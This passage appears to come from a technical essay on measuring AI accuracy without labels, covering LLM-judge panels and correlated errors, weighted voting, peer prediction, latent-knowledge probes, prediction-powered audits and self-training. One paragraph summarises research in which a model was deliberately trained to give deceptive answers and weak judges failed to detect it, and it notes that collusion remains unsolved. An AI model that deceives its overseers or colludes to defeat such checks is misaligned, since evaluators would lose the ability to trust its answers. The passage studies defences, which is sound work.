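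Some of these errors may not be errors in the usual sense. A third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most, and the answer key records only the most popular opinion. In about half of the unanimous mistakes, the models labeled something a contradiction when the human majority didn't. The models may share a looser definition of "contradiction" than the annotators. That would be a difference over what the label means, but it would still make the models' agreement a poor guide to what people think.

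Effective votes also don't measure accuracy. Hossain and colleagues combined six strong models with five weak ones and got 3.8 effective votes. But on one set of comparisons, the majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three strong models in the table. They say in their introduction that mixing strong and weak judges was the most accurate combination they tried, but this is true only of their other dataset. Weak judges may make different mistakes from strong ones just because they make many more of them.

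A panel's majority vote can be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. Correlated errors and the votes of weaker models could each explain the gap. The paper also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, and concludes that the group "knows" the answer. This is weak evidence, because 15 people guessing at random on four-option questions would include at least one right answer 98.7 per cent of the time.

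A majority vote is sometimes slightly better than the best single judge. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-model juries scored 89.61 per cent and the best single judge scored 89.55 per cent. Identifying the best judge requires labels, so someone without any may still prefer a vote as protection against picking a bad judge.

### Weighting the votes

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, improve on the simple majority by estimating each model's accuracy from how its answers match the others', much as in the three-judge calculation. If a model's accuracy is *p* and there are *K* options, the best weight for its vote under conditional independence is

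weight = log((*K* − 1) × *p* / (1 − *p*))

When judges choose between two options, a judge who is right 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one who is right 70 per cent of the time gets 0.85, so three of the weaker judges are needed to outvote the stronger one.

With four models, weighting the votes without using labels raised accuracy from 89.3 to 90.4 per cent on a benchmark of general knowledge and from 72.2 to 73.7 per cent on predicting which of two responses a dataset marked as better. On general-knowledge questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option, the majority was right 17 per cent of the time and the weighted vote still only 25 per cent. Kohli similarly found that, on the sentence pairs, weighting votes by accuracy or using Dawid and Skene's method closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when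 the correct answers were available for setting the weights.

### Asking people what others will answer

These methods use only the judges' answers. Asking each judge a second question may provide information that the answers lack.

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than predicted. One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people think it is, but the capital is Harrisburg. In PsyPost's account of a yes/no case, almost everyone expected others to answer "yes", but noticeably fewer people did, which made "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

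An example shows why this can work. Suppose that 90 per cent of people would say "yes" if Philadelphia were the capital and 60 per cent would say "yes" if it were not, and that everyone knows these two figures. People who are unsure whether it is the capital will predict that between 60 and 90 per cent will say "yes". If Philadelphia isn't the capital, the actual share is 60 per cent, below the average prediction, so the rule chooses "no". If it is, the actual share is 90 per cent, above the average prediction, so the rule chooses "yes". A majority vote would choose "yes" in both cases.

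People's predictions of others' answers contain information about how people would have voted if the truth had been different. Someone who knows that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania also tends to know that others will get it wrong, while someone who thinks it is Philadelphia has no reason to expect much disagreement. The rule needs only one question, unlike Dawid and Skene's method. On state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices, it made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote, according to MIT News.

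The rule depends on this relationship between people's predictions and the truth. If everyone predicted that the votes would split evenly, a 60 per cent "yes" vote would be surprisingly popular and the rule would give the wrong capital. It also can't help with the Emperor's height, because nobody in the crowd knows more than the folklore.

Ai and colleagues argue that the rule does worse than a majority vote for language models because models have less of the systematic bias that it corrects. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the evidence on correlated errors. Their test also differs from the original method. Instead of asking the models to predict one another's answers, they estimated the predictions from how often the models' answers coincided across many questions, after shuffling the options. Such an average can't show that a particular question has a tempting wrong answer, which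 a person who knows about Harrisburg can report. It is still unknown whether asking the models directly would help.

### Paying for answers that predict other answers

Peer prediction is a family of scoring rules that reward people for answers that help to predict what others will report. It is meant for cases where people might lie or be lazy and nobody can check them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. A separate model, which they call the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after reading another's. The participant whose answer the expert has read, the source, earns

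score = log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

If the source's answer raises the expert's estimate from 25 to 50 per cent, the score is log 2, or 0.69. If it lowers the estimate to 12.5 per cent, the score is −0.69. When all the participants and experts start from the same beliefs about how answers are related, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by being the only one to lie. No other equilibrium gives a higher average score. A second theorem allows different starting beliefs if the pool is large and diverse enough.

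In one experiment, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then trained it again to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The second round recovered most of the accuracy lost in the first, although the expert model had only 135 million parameters. In other tests, models that judged answers directly did worse than chance at spotting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked on models over 100 times larger.

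The method gives participants a reason to report what they believe, but it doesn't make their beliefs true. If everyone honestly reports the Emperor's height according to folklore, their answers predict one another well and they all score highly. The tailor could report a correct measurement and score badly, because it would be little help in predicting the other answers. Qiu and colleagues expect a better-informed source to help the expert predict others' mistakes, just as a person who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. This requires either an answer that explains the mistake or an expert that can work it out. They also leave the problem of collusion largely unsolved. If all participants swapped "true" and "false" in the same way, their answers would predict one another as well as honest ones do.

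Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, use a similar score as a training signal for several models that answer in turn, with the last one seeing all the earlier answers. Accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points. It is unclear why the method works, because as written it trains a model hardest on its own answers that did least to predict the final one, which would seem to reinforce them. (Training on majority answers raises related problems, which belong with self-training.)

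### Looking for answers that fit together

A model may contain accurate information that its answers don't reflect, for example because it has learned to imitate people's mistakes. Some researchers have tried to extract this information by looking for answers that are consistent with one another.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search. They take a yes/no question and make two versions of it, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no", then record the model's internal activity on each. A small classifier, called a probe, converts each record into a probability that the statement is true. Writing *p⁺* and *p⁻* for the two probabilities, training minimizes

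(*p⁺* + *p⁻* − 1)² + min(*p⁺*, *p⁻*)²

The first part of the formula is zero when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, as they should. The second part prevents the probe from assigning 50 per cent to every statement. Across six models and ten datasets, the probes were on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. The formula gives the same value if truth and falsehood are swapped, so one still needs another way to tell which is which.

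In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) objected that truth is only one of many things that satisfy the formula. If a coin toss for each question decides whether the probe answers (1, 0) or (0, 1), both parts of the formula are zero, although the answers have nothing to do with truth. They proved that a probe can also achieve this by tracking any yes/no property of the questions. In experiments, they added one of two irrelevant words to film reviews at random, and the probe tended to learn which word was there instead of whether the review was favourable. When the text included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probe could learn that opinion instead.

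This is another case of the two-worlds test, since the same formula fits both a probe for truth and a probe for what Alice thinks. Something besides the consistency condition must therefore explain the good results of Burns and colleagues. Most likely, truth was among the most prominent features in the models' activity on those datasets. That may often be the case, but we can't tell from the formula when it is.

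*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) proposed internal coherence maximization, which searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each one from all the others. It penalizes contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. The search changes labels one at a time and mostly keeps the changes that improve the overall score. Models trained on the resulting labels did about as well as models trained on correct ones at checking school mathematics, rating answers for truthfulness and comparing responses. The truthfulness questions target popular misconceptions, so the method wasn't simply finding the most common belief.

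The extra information comes from the model's earlier training, which has given it concepts such as "correct" that make some sets of labels easier to predict than others. The method works only if the desired concept is prominent. When Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than chance at recovering it. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tried several such methods on harder datasets. Some datasets contained a feature more prominent than truth, some had many more true statements than false ones, and some included questions the model could not answer. No method did reliably well on any of these challenges, and combining methods helped only partly.

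### Checking whether sources are independent

A sensible first step is to look for a common cause of error, such as a textbook or image that the sources share. Choosing language models from different companies gives little assurance that their errors are independent. Among strong models, Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among three of Google's models. *SynthAVE* found a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them, so a new family adds more independent evidence than a new prompt does.

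With four judges, the answers can be used to test for independence. In the symmetric case, independence implies that *m₁₂* × *m₃₄* equals *m₁₃* × *m₂₄*, because both are the product of all four values of *a*. Suppose two independent radiologists, each right 90 per cent of the time, join the two copies of the program as judges 3 and 4. The first product is 1 × 0.64 = 0.64 and the second is 0.48 × 0.48 = 0.23, so the copying is obvious. But if all four judges share the same blind spot, every pair agrees equally often and the products match, so passing the test is weak evidence of independence.

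A sample with trusted answers allows better checks for shared errors. Kohli grouped items by how much people disagreed about them, then shuffled each judge's errors among items in the same group. This preserved the error rates but removed any link between the judges' errors on individual items. In 10,000 shuffles, the average correlation between judges' errors was 0.06 and none came near the observed 0.39, so difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, couldn't explain the shared errors.

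An average correlation can also hide the errors that matter. Hossain and colleagues found that when a small group of judges shared a weakness, the panel's measured correlation could fall even as its majority decisions became less reliable. It helps to check which judges fail together and on what kind of item.

The easiest way to check for shared mistakes is to get the true answer for a few items on which every judge agrees. Judges with the same blind spot can be unanimously wrong, and the usual practice of sending only disagreements to an expert misses these mistakes. In the example of the three radiologists, about a quarter of the unanimous answers are wrong, whereas the independence model predicts fewer than one in a thousand. Biopsies of ten randomly chosen patients on whom the radiologists agreed would reveal at least one mistake 95 per cent of the time.

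## Spending a small number of true labels well

Ten biopsies can show that the radiologists on a panel all miss the same kind of case. With a few hundred true labels on randomly chosen items, a statistician can also measure how far the shared mistakes shift an estimate, then subtract that shift.

Suppose a company wants to know what share of a model's 10,000 outputs are acceptable. A second model, acting as judge, passes 86 per cent of them. The standard error of this figure is only 0.35 points, but it is the judge's pass rate, not the share of acceptable outputs. The company therefore picks 300 outputs at random and asks experts to check them. The judge turns out to have wrongly passed 12 per cent of the 300 and wrongly failed 3 per cent, so the corrected rate is

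86 − 12 + 3 = 77 per cent

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) named this approach in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. It averages the model's predictions over all the items, then adds the average correction from a random sample of trusted labels. For a simple average, as they note, this is the difference estimator from survey sampling. They extended it to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, and proved that the confidence intervals are valid whatever model supplies the predictions, though a bad model makes them wider. The method treats the experts' labels as the truth, so the 77 per cent still includes any mistakes the experts share.

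The correction for each audited output is −1 if the judge wrongly passed it, +1 if it wrongly failed it and 0 otherwise. These corrections have a variance of 0.12 + 0.03 − 0.09², or 0.142, and the verdicts themselves have a variance of 0.86 × 0.14, or 0.120. Therefore

standard error = √(0.142/300 + 0.120/10,000) = 0.022

or 2.2 points. The 300 audits alone would have given 2.4 points. The audits removed a bias of 9 points, while the 10,000 judgements added only as much precision as about 65 more audits would have.

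The judgements help by showing when the random sample was unlucky. If the judge passes 88 per cent of the audited outputs but 86 per cent of all outputs, the sample probably contains slightly too many good ones, and the method subtracts 2 points from the experts' average. That adjustment is too large for a judge this unreliable. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that multiplying the adjustment by any fixed weight introduces no bias, and *PPI++* (2023) chooses the weight from the data. The best weight here is about 0.63, which reduces the standard error to 2.1 points and makes the judgements worth about 115 audits. Another million judgements would be worth about five more audits.

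### The factor-of-two limit

The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the truth. With unlimited judgements and the best weight, *n* audits are worth

*n* / (1 − ρ²)

audits without a judge. In the example ρ² is 0.28, so 300 audits are worth at most 419. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no unbiased method can do better when every output simply passes or fails and chance decides which ones get a true label. They also showed that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the model it judges is right. Each audit then counts at most double, so the judge saves at most half the labels.

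A judge that passed every output unread would agree with the truth exactly as often as the model was right, so the condition covers judges that agree with the truth no more often than that. A judge covered by the condition can still be useful. Suppose 2 per cent of outputs are bad, and the judge fails all of them along with an equal number of good ones. It agrees with the truth 98 per cent of the time, the same as if it had passed everything, but each audit is worth 1.96 audits done without the judge. The audits are still needed to find out what share of the judge's rejections are right.

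The condition doesn't cover the company's judge, which agrees with the experts on 85 per cent of outputs, while the model is right on only 77 per cent. Dorner and colleagues extend their result to this case. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, prediction-powered inference multiplies the value of the labels by at most 2/ε. Here ε is 15/23, so the limit is about 3, and the actual factor is 1.4.

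A judge can agree with the true labels on most outputs without reducing the number of audits needed. Suppose a model is right 95 per cent of the time and the judge passes 95 per cent of its outputs at random. The judge's verdicts will match the true labels on 90.5 per cent of outputs, and its pass rate will equal the model's accuracy, but the verdicts won't help because they are unrelated to which outputs are correct.

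Uncorrected verdicts can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge's answers serve as the key to 100 yes/no questions, and the judge gets 84 of them right. Two models also get those 84 right. Of the other 16, the weaker model gets 6 right and the better one gets 12. Each model loses a point for every correct answer on those 16, because the key is wrong there, so the weaker model scores 94 and the better one 88.

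Dorner and colleagues ran tests on MMLU and on MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' answers. With pass/fail verdicts, the best possible factor stayed below two, often well below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped somewhat. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem holds for any model that meets its condition.

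The gain can also be zero. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) used model judges to help estimate workers' average ratings from a small labelled sample. The estimates typically varied as much as those from human labels alone, and the confidence intervals were wider at every labelling budget. The judges' scores explained at most 8.5 per cent of the variance in individual ratings (ρ² = 0.085). At that level the formula allows a gain of only 9 per cent, so the result isn't surprising.

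The factor-of-two limit matters most where judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. A program that checks a proposed factorization by multiplying two primes makes far fewer mistakes than a model that has to find the factors, and using such a program as the judge can reduce the number of true labels needed by much more than a factor of two.

### Reusing the labels for another model

A company that tests a new model every month wants to audit once and reuse the correction. Suppose the judge passes 80 per cent of the next model's outputs. Subtracting the same 9 points gives 71 per cent, but the correction should probably be larger, because a worse model produces more bad outputs for the judge to pass wrongly.

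In the audit, the judge passed 96 per cent of the good outputs (its sensitivity) and failed 48 per cent of the bad ones (its specificity). If these two rates stay the same for the new model, then

true rate = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives 77 per cent for the first model, as before, and 63 per cent for the second. The formula comes from epidemiology, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They show that it remains valid when the share of good answers differs between the audited and new outputs, while prediction-powered inference becomes biased.

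The formula loses precision because dividing by 0.44 magnifies every error. With 300 random audits, its standard error for the first model is 3.9 points, worse than the 2.4 points from ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge that is equally reliable on good and bad outputs must be right more than 85 per cent of the time before the formula can beat human labels alone. A judge that is right 90 per cent of the time helps only if the model's accuracy is between 17 and 83 per cent. None of the seven judges they tried was good enough on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

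The judge's error rates may also differ between models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared Google's Gemma 3 12B with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, using Mistral Large as the judge.

| Gemma's lead over Qwen (points) | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −4.6 |
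| Formula, one audit for both models | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| *PPI++*, an audit for each model | +14.9 | −0.9 |

In biology, the formula made the judge's error much worse, giving a 95 per cent interval of −49 to −19. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones, was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Separate audits gave the correct direction, but their interval, 5.9 to 23.7, also missed the true difference.

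That gap between 0.38 and 0.09 was a clear warning. In mathematics, the judge's quality did not differ significantly between the two models, so there was no such warning, but the shared audit still gave Qwen a false lead with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model and whether the models shared an audit. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lets the error rates vary between groups of outputs, which may help where the groups are known. Reusing an audit seems acceptable for rough monitoring, but anyone ranking two similar models should audit both.

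### Random and targeted audits

Sending experts the outputs that look most suspicious is a good way to find faults to fix, but the audited outputs then no longer resemble the rest. If the company recorded each output's chance of being audited, it can correct for this by weighting each audited output by the inverse of that chance, so an output that had a 1 in 50 chance counts as 50 outputs.

Suppose the company had audited 150 of the 8,600 outputs that the judge passed and 150 of the 1,400 that it failed. The experts accepted 129 of the first group and 32 of the second, or 54 per cent of all 300. Each audited pass represents about 57.3 outputs, and each audited fail represents about 9.3. Weighting the accepted outputs by these numbers gives an estimate of about 7,695 acceptable outputs out of 10,000, or 77 per cent.

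The reweighted estimate is unbiased, but its standard error is 2.5 points, slightly worse than that of a plain random audit without the judge, because half the labels went to a group that makes up only 14 per cent of the outputs. The best split would put about 250 audits on passes and 50 on fails, reducing the standard error to 2.1 points. In general, the best split makes the number of audits in each group proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its true labels.

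Targeting helps more when failures are rare and something predicts them. Suppose 1 per cent of outputs are dangerous, and a warning flag covers 5 per cent of outputs, including four-fifths of the dangerous ones. A random audit of 300 outputs would estimate the failure rate with a standard error of 0.57 percentage points. Auditing 100 flagged outputs and 200 unflagged ones reduces the standard error to 0.36 points, which would take about 770 random audits. But the unflagged sample will usually contain at most one failure, and a single failure there raises the estimate by almost half a point. Skipping the unflagged outputs would be worse, because the company would have no evidence about the failures that the flag misses.

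Choosing more informative cases to label doesn't correct bias in the labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes an experiment that used 120 comparisons by a model judge to find the best items in a list. Choosing more informative comparisons raised the share of top items found from 0.50 to only 0.51. Modelling the judge's bias alone raised it to 0.61, and doing both raised it to 0.82.

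### When only accepted cases have labels

Reweighting fails when some cases had no chance of a label. A bank, for example, has repayment records only for people it lent to. This is called the selective labels problem.

Suppose the experts check only outputs that the judge passed, because customers never see the others. They find 86 per cent of these acceptable, which happens to equal the judge's pass rate. If the company uses that figure for all outputs, its estimate is 9 points too high. If it treats the checked outputs as a random sample and applies prediction-powered inference, it subtracts 14 points from the judge's 86 and gets 72 per cent, which is 5 points too low. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, likewise found that every method they tested, including using the labelled cases alone, was biased when the chance of a missing label depended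 on what the label would have been. Without further assumptions, the company knows only that between 74 and 88 per cent of all outputs are acceptable, depending on how many of the 1,400 outputs the judge rejected are acceptable.

The problem is worse when the people making decisions know things that are not in the data. Imagine 1,000 loan applicants on low incomes. Loan officers lend to the 200 who impressed them in an interview, and 10 of these default. A model trained on these loans, with data on incomes but not interviews, will predict that people on low incomes default 5 per cent of the time. If 200 of the other 800 would have defaulted, the true rate for all 1,000 is 21 per cent.

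The remedy is to label a random sample of the rejected cases. The bank could lend to 40 of the 800 rejected applicants, chosen by lottery, and count each as 20 people. This costs money, and the equivalent in medicine may be unethical. Labeling a model's rejected outputs is cheap, since experts can read them without releasing them.

### Failures too rare to appear

Suppose the company audits 300 outputs for dangerous content and finds none. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which is wrong. If the true failure rate is *r*, the chance of 300 clean checks is (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent when *r* is 1 per cent. So the company can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 1 per cent, or 100 dangerous outputs in every 10,000.

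If *n* checks find no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean checks. A single failure among 300 checks raises the limit from 1 to 1.6 per cent. If the experts notice only half the failures they look at, the limit after 300 clean checks is 2 per cent.

Wang proposes that no method of auditing calibration can detect a gap between confidence and accuracy as large as the model's error rate when the number of labels times the error rate is below about 1. By this rule, auditing a model that errs 1 per cent of the time takes at least about 100 labels. The rule is useful, but the figure of 1 comes from simulations, and the proof rules out detection only for about a thirtieth as many labels.

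It is also a weak standard. With 100 labels, an error rate of 1 per cent produces one error on average, and a rate of 2 per cent produces two. By the two-worlds formula, even the best possible test confuses these rates a third of the time. With 1,000 labels, it still confuses them about 9 per cent of the time.

Wang also calculates how much an auditor gains by choosing which examples to label. The auditor first spreads half the labels over different confidence levels to learn where the model is overconfident or underconfident, then uses the rest to measure the gap between confidence and accuracy where its direction is clear. The estimation error then shrinks with the square root of the number of labels instead of the cube root. For 10,000 labels and an error rate of 16 per cent, Wang puts the gain at about fivefold, although the stated formula gives 8.5 and leaves out unknown constants. This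 gain applies to calibration error, which has to be measured at every confidence level. For a plain failure rate, the estimation error already shrinks with the square root, and the gain from targeting depends on how well the warning flag identifies failures.

### An audit plan

The company should first write down what counts as acceptable, which outputs the figure should cover and how large an error would change its decision. A pilot of about 100 random audits then gives a rough idea of the judge's mistakes and of how many labels the full audit needs. With a judge like the one in the example, a margin of 3 points either way requires about 550 audits, compared with about 760 without a judge. If failures are rare, the number should come from the 3/*n* rule instead. Fixing the number of audits in advance prevents anyone from stopping when the result looks good.

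The sample should come from all the outputs, including those the judge failed, and the company should record each output's chance of selection. The experts should not see the judge's verdicts, because these could lead them into the same mistakes. Having two experts label some outputs separately gives an idea of how reliable the labels are. The report should include the raw pass rate, how often the judge made each kind of mistake, and the corrected pass rate with its interval.

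Engineers should not then use the same labels to improve the judge. If they rewrite its instructions until it agrees with the 300 audits, it will look better on them than on other outputs, and the correction will be too small. Song and colleagues found that reusing training labels in this way made confidence intervals too narrow. When there are too few labels to split into separate sets, Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, suggest training on some of the labels, correcting with the rest, and rotating which labels serve each purpose.

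An audit is out of date once the judge, its instructions, the model or the mix of requests changes, and any one of these changes is reason enough to repeat it. An unexplained change in the judge's pass rate is another sign that the audit is out of date. A steady pass rate is only weak evidence that the audit still holds, since the model could get worse while the judge becomes more lenient.

A small continuing audit is more reliable. If the company checks 50 random outputs a month, it should expect the experts to disagree with the judge on seven or eight. If the judge's error rate hasn't changed, fourteen or more disagreements would occur only about 1 per cent of the time. The company should count wrongful passes and wrongful fails separately, because the correction depends on the difference between them. If wrongful passes rise from 12 to 14 per cent of outputs and wrongful fails drop from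 3 to 1 per cent, total disagreement stays at 15 per cent, but the correction grows from 9 points to 13.

Wang suggests calculating an audit's expiry date by dividing the error one can tolerate by the rate of drift. If the company can tolerate 3 points and the correction drifts by half a point a month, the audit stays valid for six months. A month's 50 labels are too few to measure drift that slow, since they determine the correction only to within about 5 points, so the company would have to pool many months of labels or repeat the full audit twice a year.

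## Training or selecting answers with a model's own judgement

Developers who want more accurate answers but have no labels often rely on the model's own judgement. They sample several answers to each question and let a verifier choose among them. A verifier is any person, program or model that accepts or rejects a proposed answer. Developers may also train the model on the accepted answers. Accuracy often rises even when the verifier is the model itself, which seems to conflict with the principle that no processing can reveal a shared error.

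### The ceiling on resampling

Suppose a model gets a question right with probability *p* on each try, and a verifier accepts right answers at rate *t* and wrong ones at rate *f*. A share *pt* of all tries will be right and accepted, and a share (1 − *p*)*f* will be wrong and accepted. Therefore

chance that an accepted answer is right = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The number of tries isn't in the formula. More tries make it more likely that the verifier accepts something, but the accepted answer is no more likely to be right. The table assumes that the verifier accepts every right answer (*t* = 1).

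| Chance that one try is right | Accepted answers that are right, if *f* = 0.1 | If *f* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 30% | 81% | 98% |
| 5% | 34% | 84% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% |

When the verifier accepts an answer, the odds that it is right are multiplied by *t*/*f*, which is 10 in the middle column. That is enough for an easy question, but if the model rarely gets a question right, most of the accepted answers are still wrong.

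The formula applies to one question at a time, and using an average over questions can mislead. Suppose a model gets half the questions on a test right 90 per cent of the time and the other half right 5 per cent of the time, an average of 47.5 per cent. With *f* at 0.1, the formula turns that average into 90 per cent. But sampling answers to each question until the verifier accepts one will give right answers on 99 per cent of the easy half and 34 per cent of the hard half, or 67 per cent overall.

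In *Inference Scaling fLaws*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made this argument about programming, where developers can resample until a program passes its tests. On two benchmarks whose tests missed some faults, the programs that passed were wrong more often when they came from weaker models, so resampling couldn't bring a weak model up to the single-try accuracy of a sufficiently strong one. They also calculated that the best number of tries can be below ten if a wrong program does more harm than no program.

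*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) measured a limit of this kind. A language model with 4 billion parameters had to write a small text-editing program from two examples of what the program should do, and an interpreter then ran the program on further examples. With 64 tries at each of 200 easier tasks, the model found a program that fitted the two examples on 79 per cent of the tasks, but a correct program on only 68 per cent. For 11 per cent of the tasks, therefore, every program that fitted the two examples was wrong, and no way of choosing among them could have helped.

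A better verifier helps when at least one attempt is correct. With eight attempts per task, the programs that passed the first check disagreed with one another on about a quarter of the tasks. On those tasks, picking one without further evidence gave a correct program 53 per cent of the time, while a critic that Strozzi had trained on programs the interpreter had marked picked a correct one 92.5 per cent of the time.

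Running the same verifier again removes only its random errors, so any mistake it always misses will still pass. This is a particular risk when a model checks its own work, because the misconception that caused a mistake can also keep the model from noticing it.

### What training adds to selection

In self-training, the model answers each question several times, and a verifier or a majority vote selects some of the answers. Developers train the model to give the selected answers, then repeat the process with the new model. If this works, a single answer becomes about as good as one selected from many. STaR, a well-known version from 2022, kept the solutions that reached the true answer, so it needed labels but didn't need people to write out the reasoning.

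One explanation for the gains is that models may be better at checking answers than at producing them. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, turned this idea into a simple model of training. They compare the quality of an answer that the model gives directly with the quality of the one it picks after generating several. Write *Uₛ* and *Uᵥ* for the two scores, where lower is better. They assume that

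d*Uₛ*/d*t* = −α*E* and d*Uᵥ*/d*t* = −β*E*

Here *t* is training time and *E* grows with the gap between the scores. They also assume that α is larger than β, so the model's direct answers catch up with its selected ones. If *E* is simply proportional to the gap, the gap shrinks exponentially, and both scores approach

(α*Uᵥ* − β*Uₛ*) / (α − β)

with the starting scores on the right. If a model starts at 10 for direct answers and 8 for selected ones, and its checking never improves (β = 0), training ends at 8, the level that it could already reach by selecting. If direct answers improve twice as fast as selected ones, both end at 6. In this model, bringing outside data into the checking step raises the quality that training can reach, and it makes little difference when the data arrive.

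The exponential curves fitted the experiments well, but Sun and colleagues mostly measured quality by the model's own uncertainty about its answers. A model that grew certain that the Emperor is 180 cm tall would score as more capable, whatever his real height. The curves are therefore good evidence that training converges, but weaker evidence about the model's final accuracy.

Another explanation is sharpening, which Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed in 2025. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) summarize it as training that concentrates probability on answers the model was already likely to give, without introducing anything new. For example, a model might answer each of 60 questions correctly on 60 per cent of tries, and each of another 40 on only 20 per cent, because it gives a particular wrong answer more often. On a single try, it would get about 44 of the 100 right.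 Training it to always give its most common answer would raise that to 60. But before training it would have solved about 96 of the questions at least once in ten tries, and afterwards it would solve only 60 however often it tried.

A user who asks a question once is better off after training. The gain comes from information already in the model, namely how often it gave each answer. On the 40 questions where the model's most common answer was wrong, training has made it consistently wrong.

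### Gains without true answers

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) reported that models rarely fixed their own reasoning errors without outside feedback. Those models were much weaker than today's, but *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) found a similar problem in Qwen3-8B, a model from 2025. On science questions that the model had failed in every trial attempt, criticizing and revising its own answers raised its accuracy from 1.5 to only 2.1 per cent. In mathematics, the scores it gave its own answers rose from round to round while its accuracy stalled.

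In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) had more success with a very strict filter on the training data. They gave Qwen3 models questions in mathematics, science and programming without answers. Each model wrote eight solutions to each question and checked every solution in three ways. It guessed the question from the solution and compared the guess with the real question, then looked for errors of fact and logic, then judged whether the answer was correct. It ran every check five times, and only solutions that passed every time became training data.

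The accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 59.3 to 69.3 per cent on the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 39.3 to 46.0 per cent on a similar contest. Its average gains were 8.4 points in mathematics, 5.6 in science and 4.2 in programming. (The abstract gives 16.7, 11.1 and 8.3, which are sums over two tests in each subject.) The filter mattered, because training on unfiltered solutions made the model worse at programming. In mathematics, simply asking the model whether each solution was correct gave an average gain of only 4.9 points. The trained model did slightly better on one try than the original did with up to 168 calls per problem for sampling and checking.

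These results are good evidence that a model can improve by filtering its own answers, but the size of the gains is uncertain. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a ten-point gain is three more correct answers, and the published error bars show variation across repeated attempts at the same problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, one of the science tests, the smallest model started at 12.3 per cent and the largest at 8.7, so the 4-billion-parameter model's gain of 1.5 points means little. Lee and Liang also used questions with known answers to choose which version of each trained model to keep.

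Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Better, Faster*, compared self-training with and without true answers. Their method, HSIR, samples ten solutions to each question, rescues failed solutions that had reached the right answer partway through, and drops repetitive ones. Its main results depend on true answers, but in an appendix the researchers used the model's own majority answers instead. Averaged over three Qwen2.5 models and two tests, one of medical questions and one of school mathematics, accuracy rose from 62.5 to 68.6 per cent with majority answers and to 69.2 per cent with true answers. Majority answers therefore produced about nine-tenths of the gain from true answers.

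The smallest model's improvement is surprising. It started at 38 per cent on the four-option medical questions, so many of its majority labels were probably wrong, yet training on them still raised its score to 45 per cent. Some of this gain may have come from shorter answers rather than better medical judgement. Training on majority labels made the models' answers 28 per cent shorter on average, and an answer that hit the length limit before naming an option would have counted as wrong.

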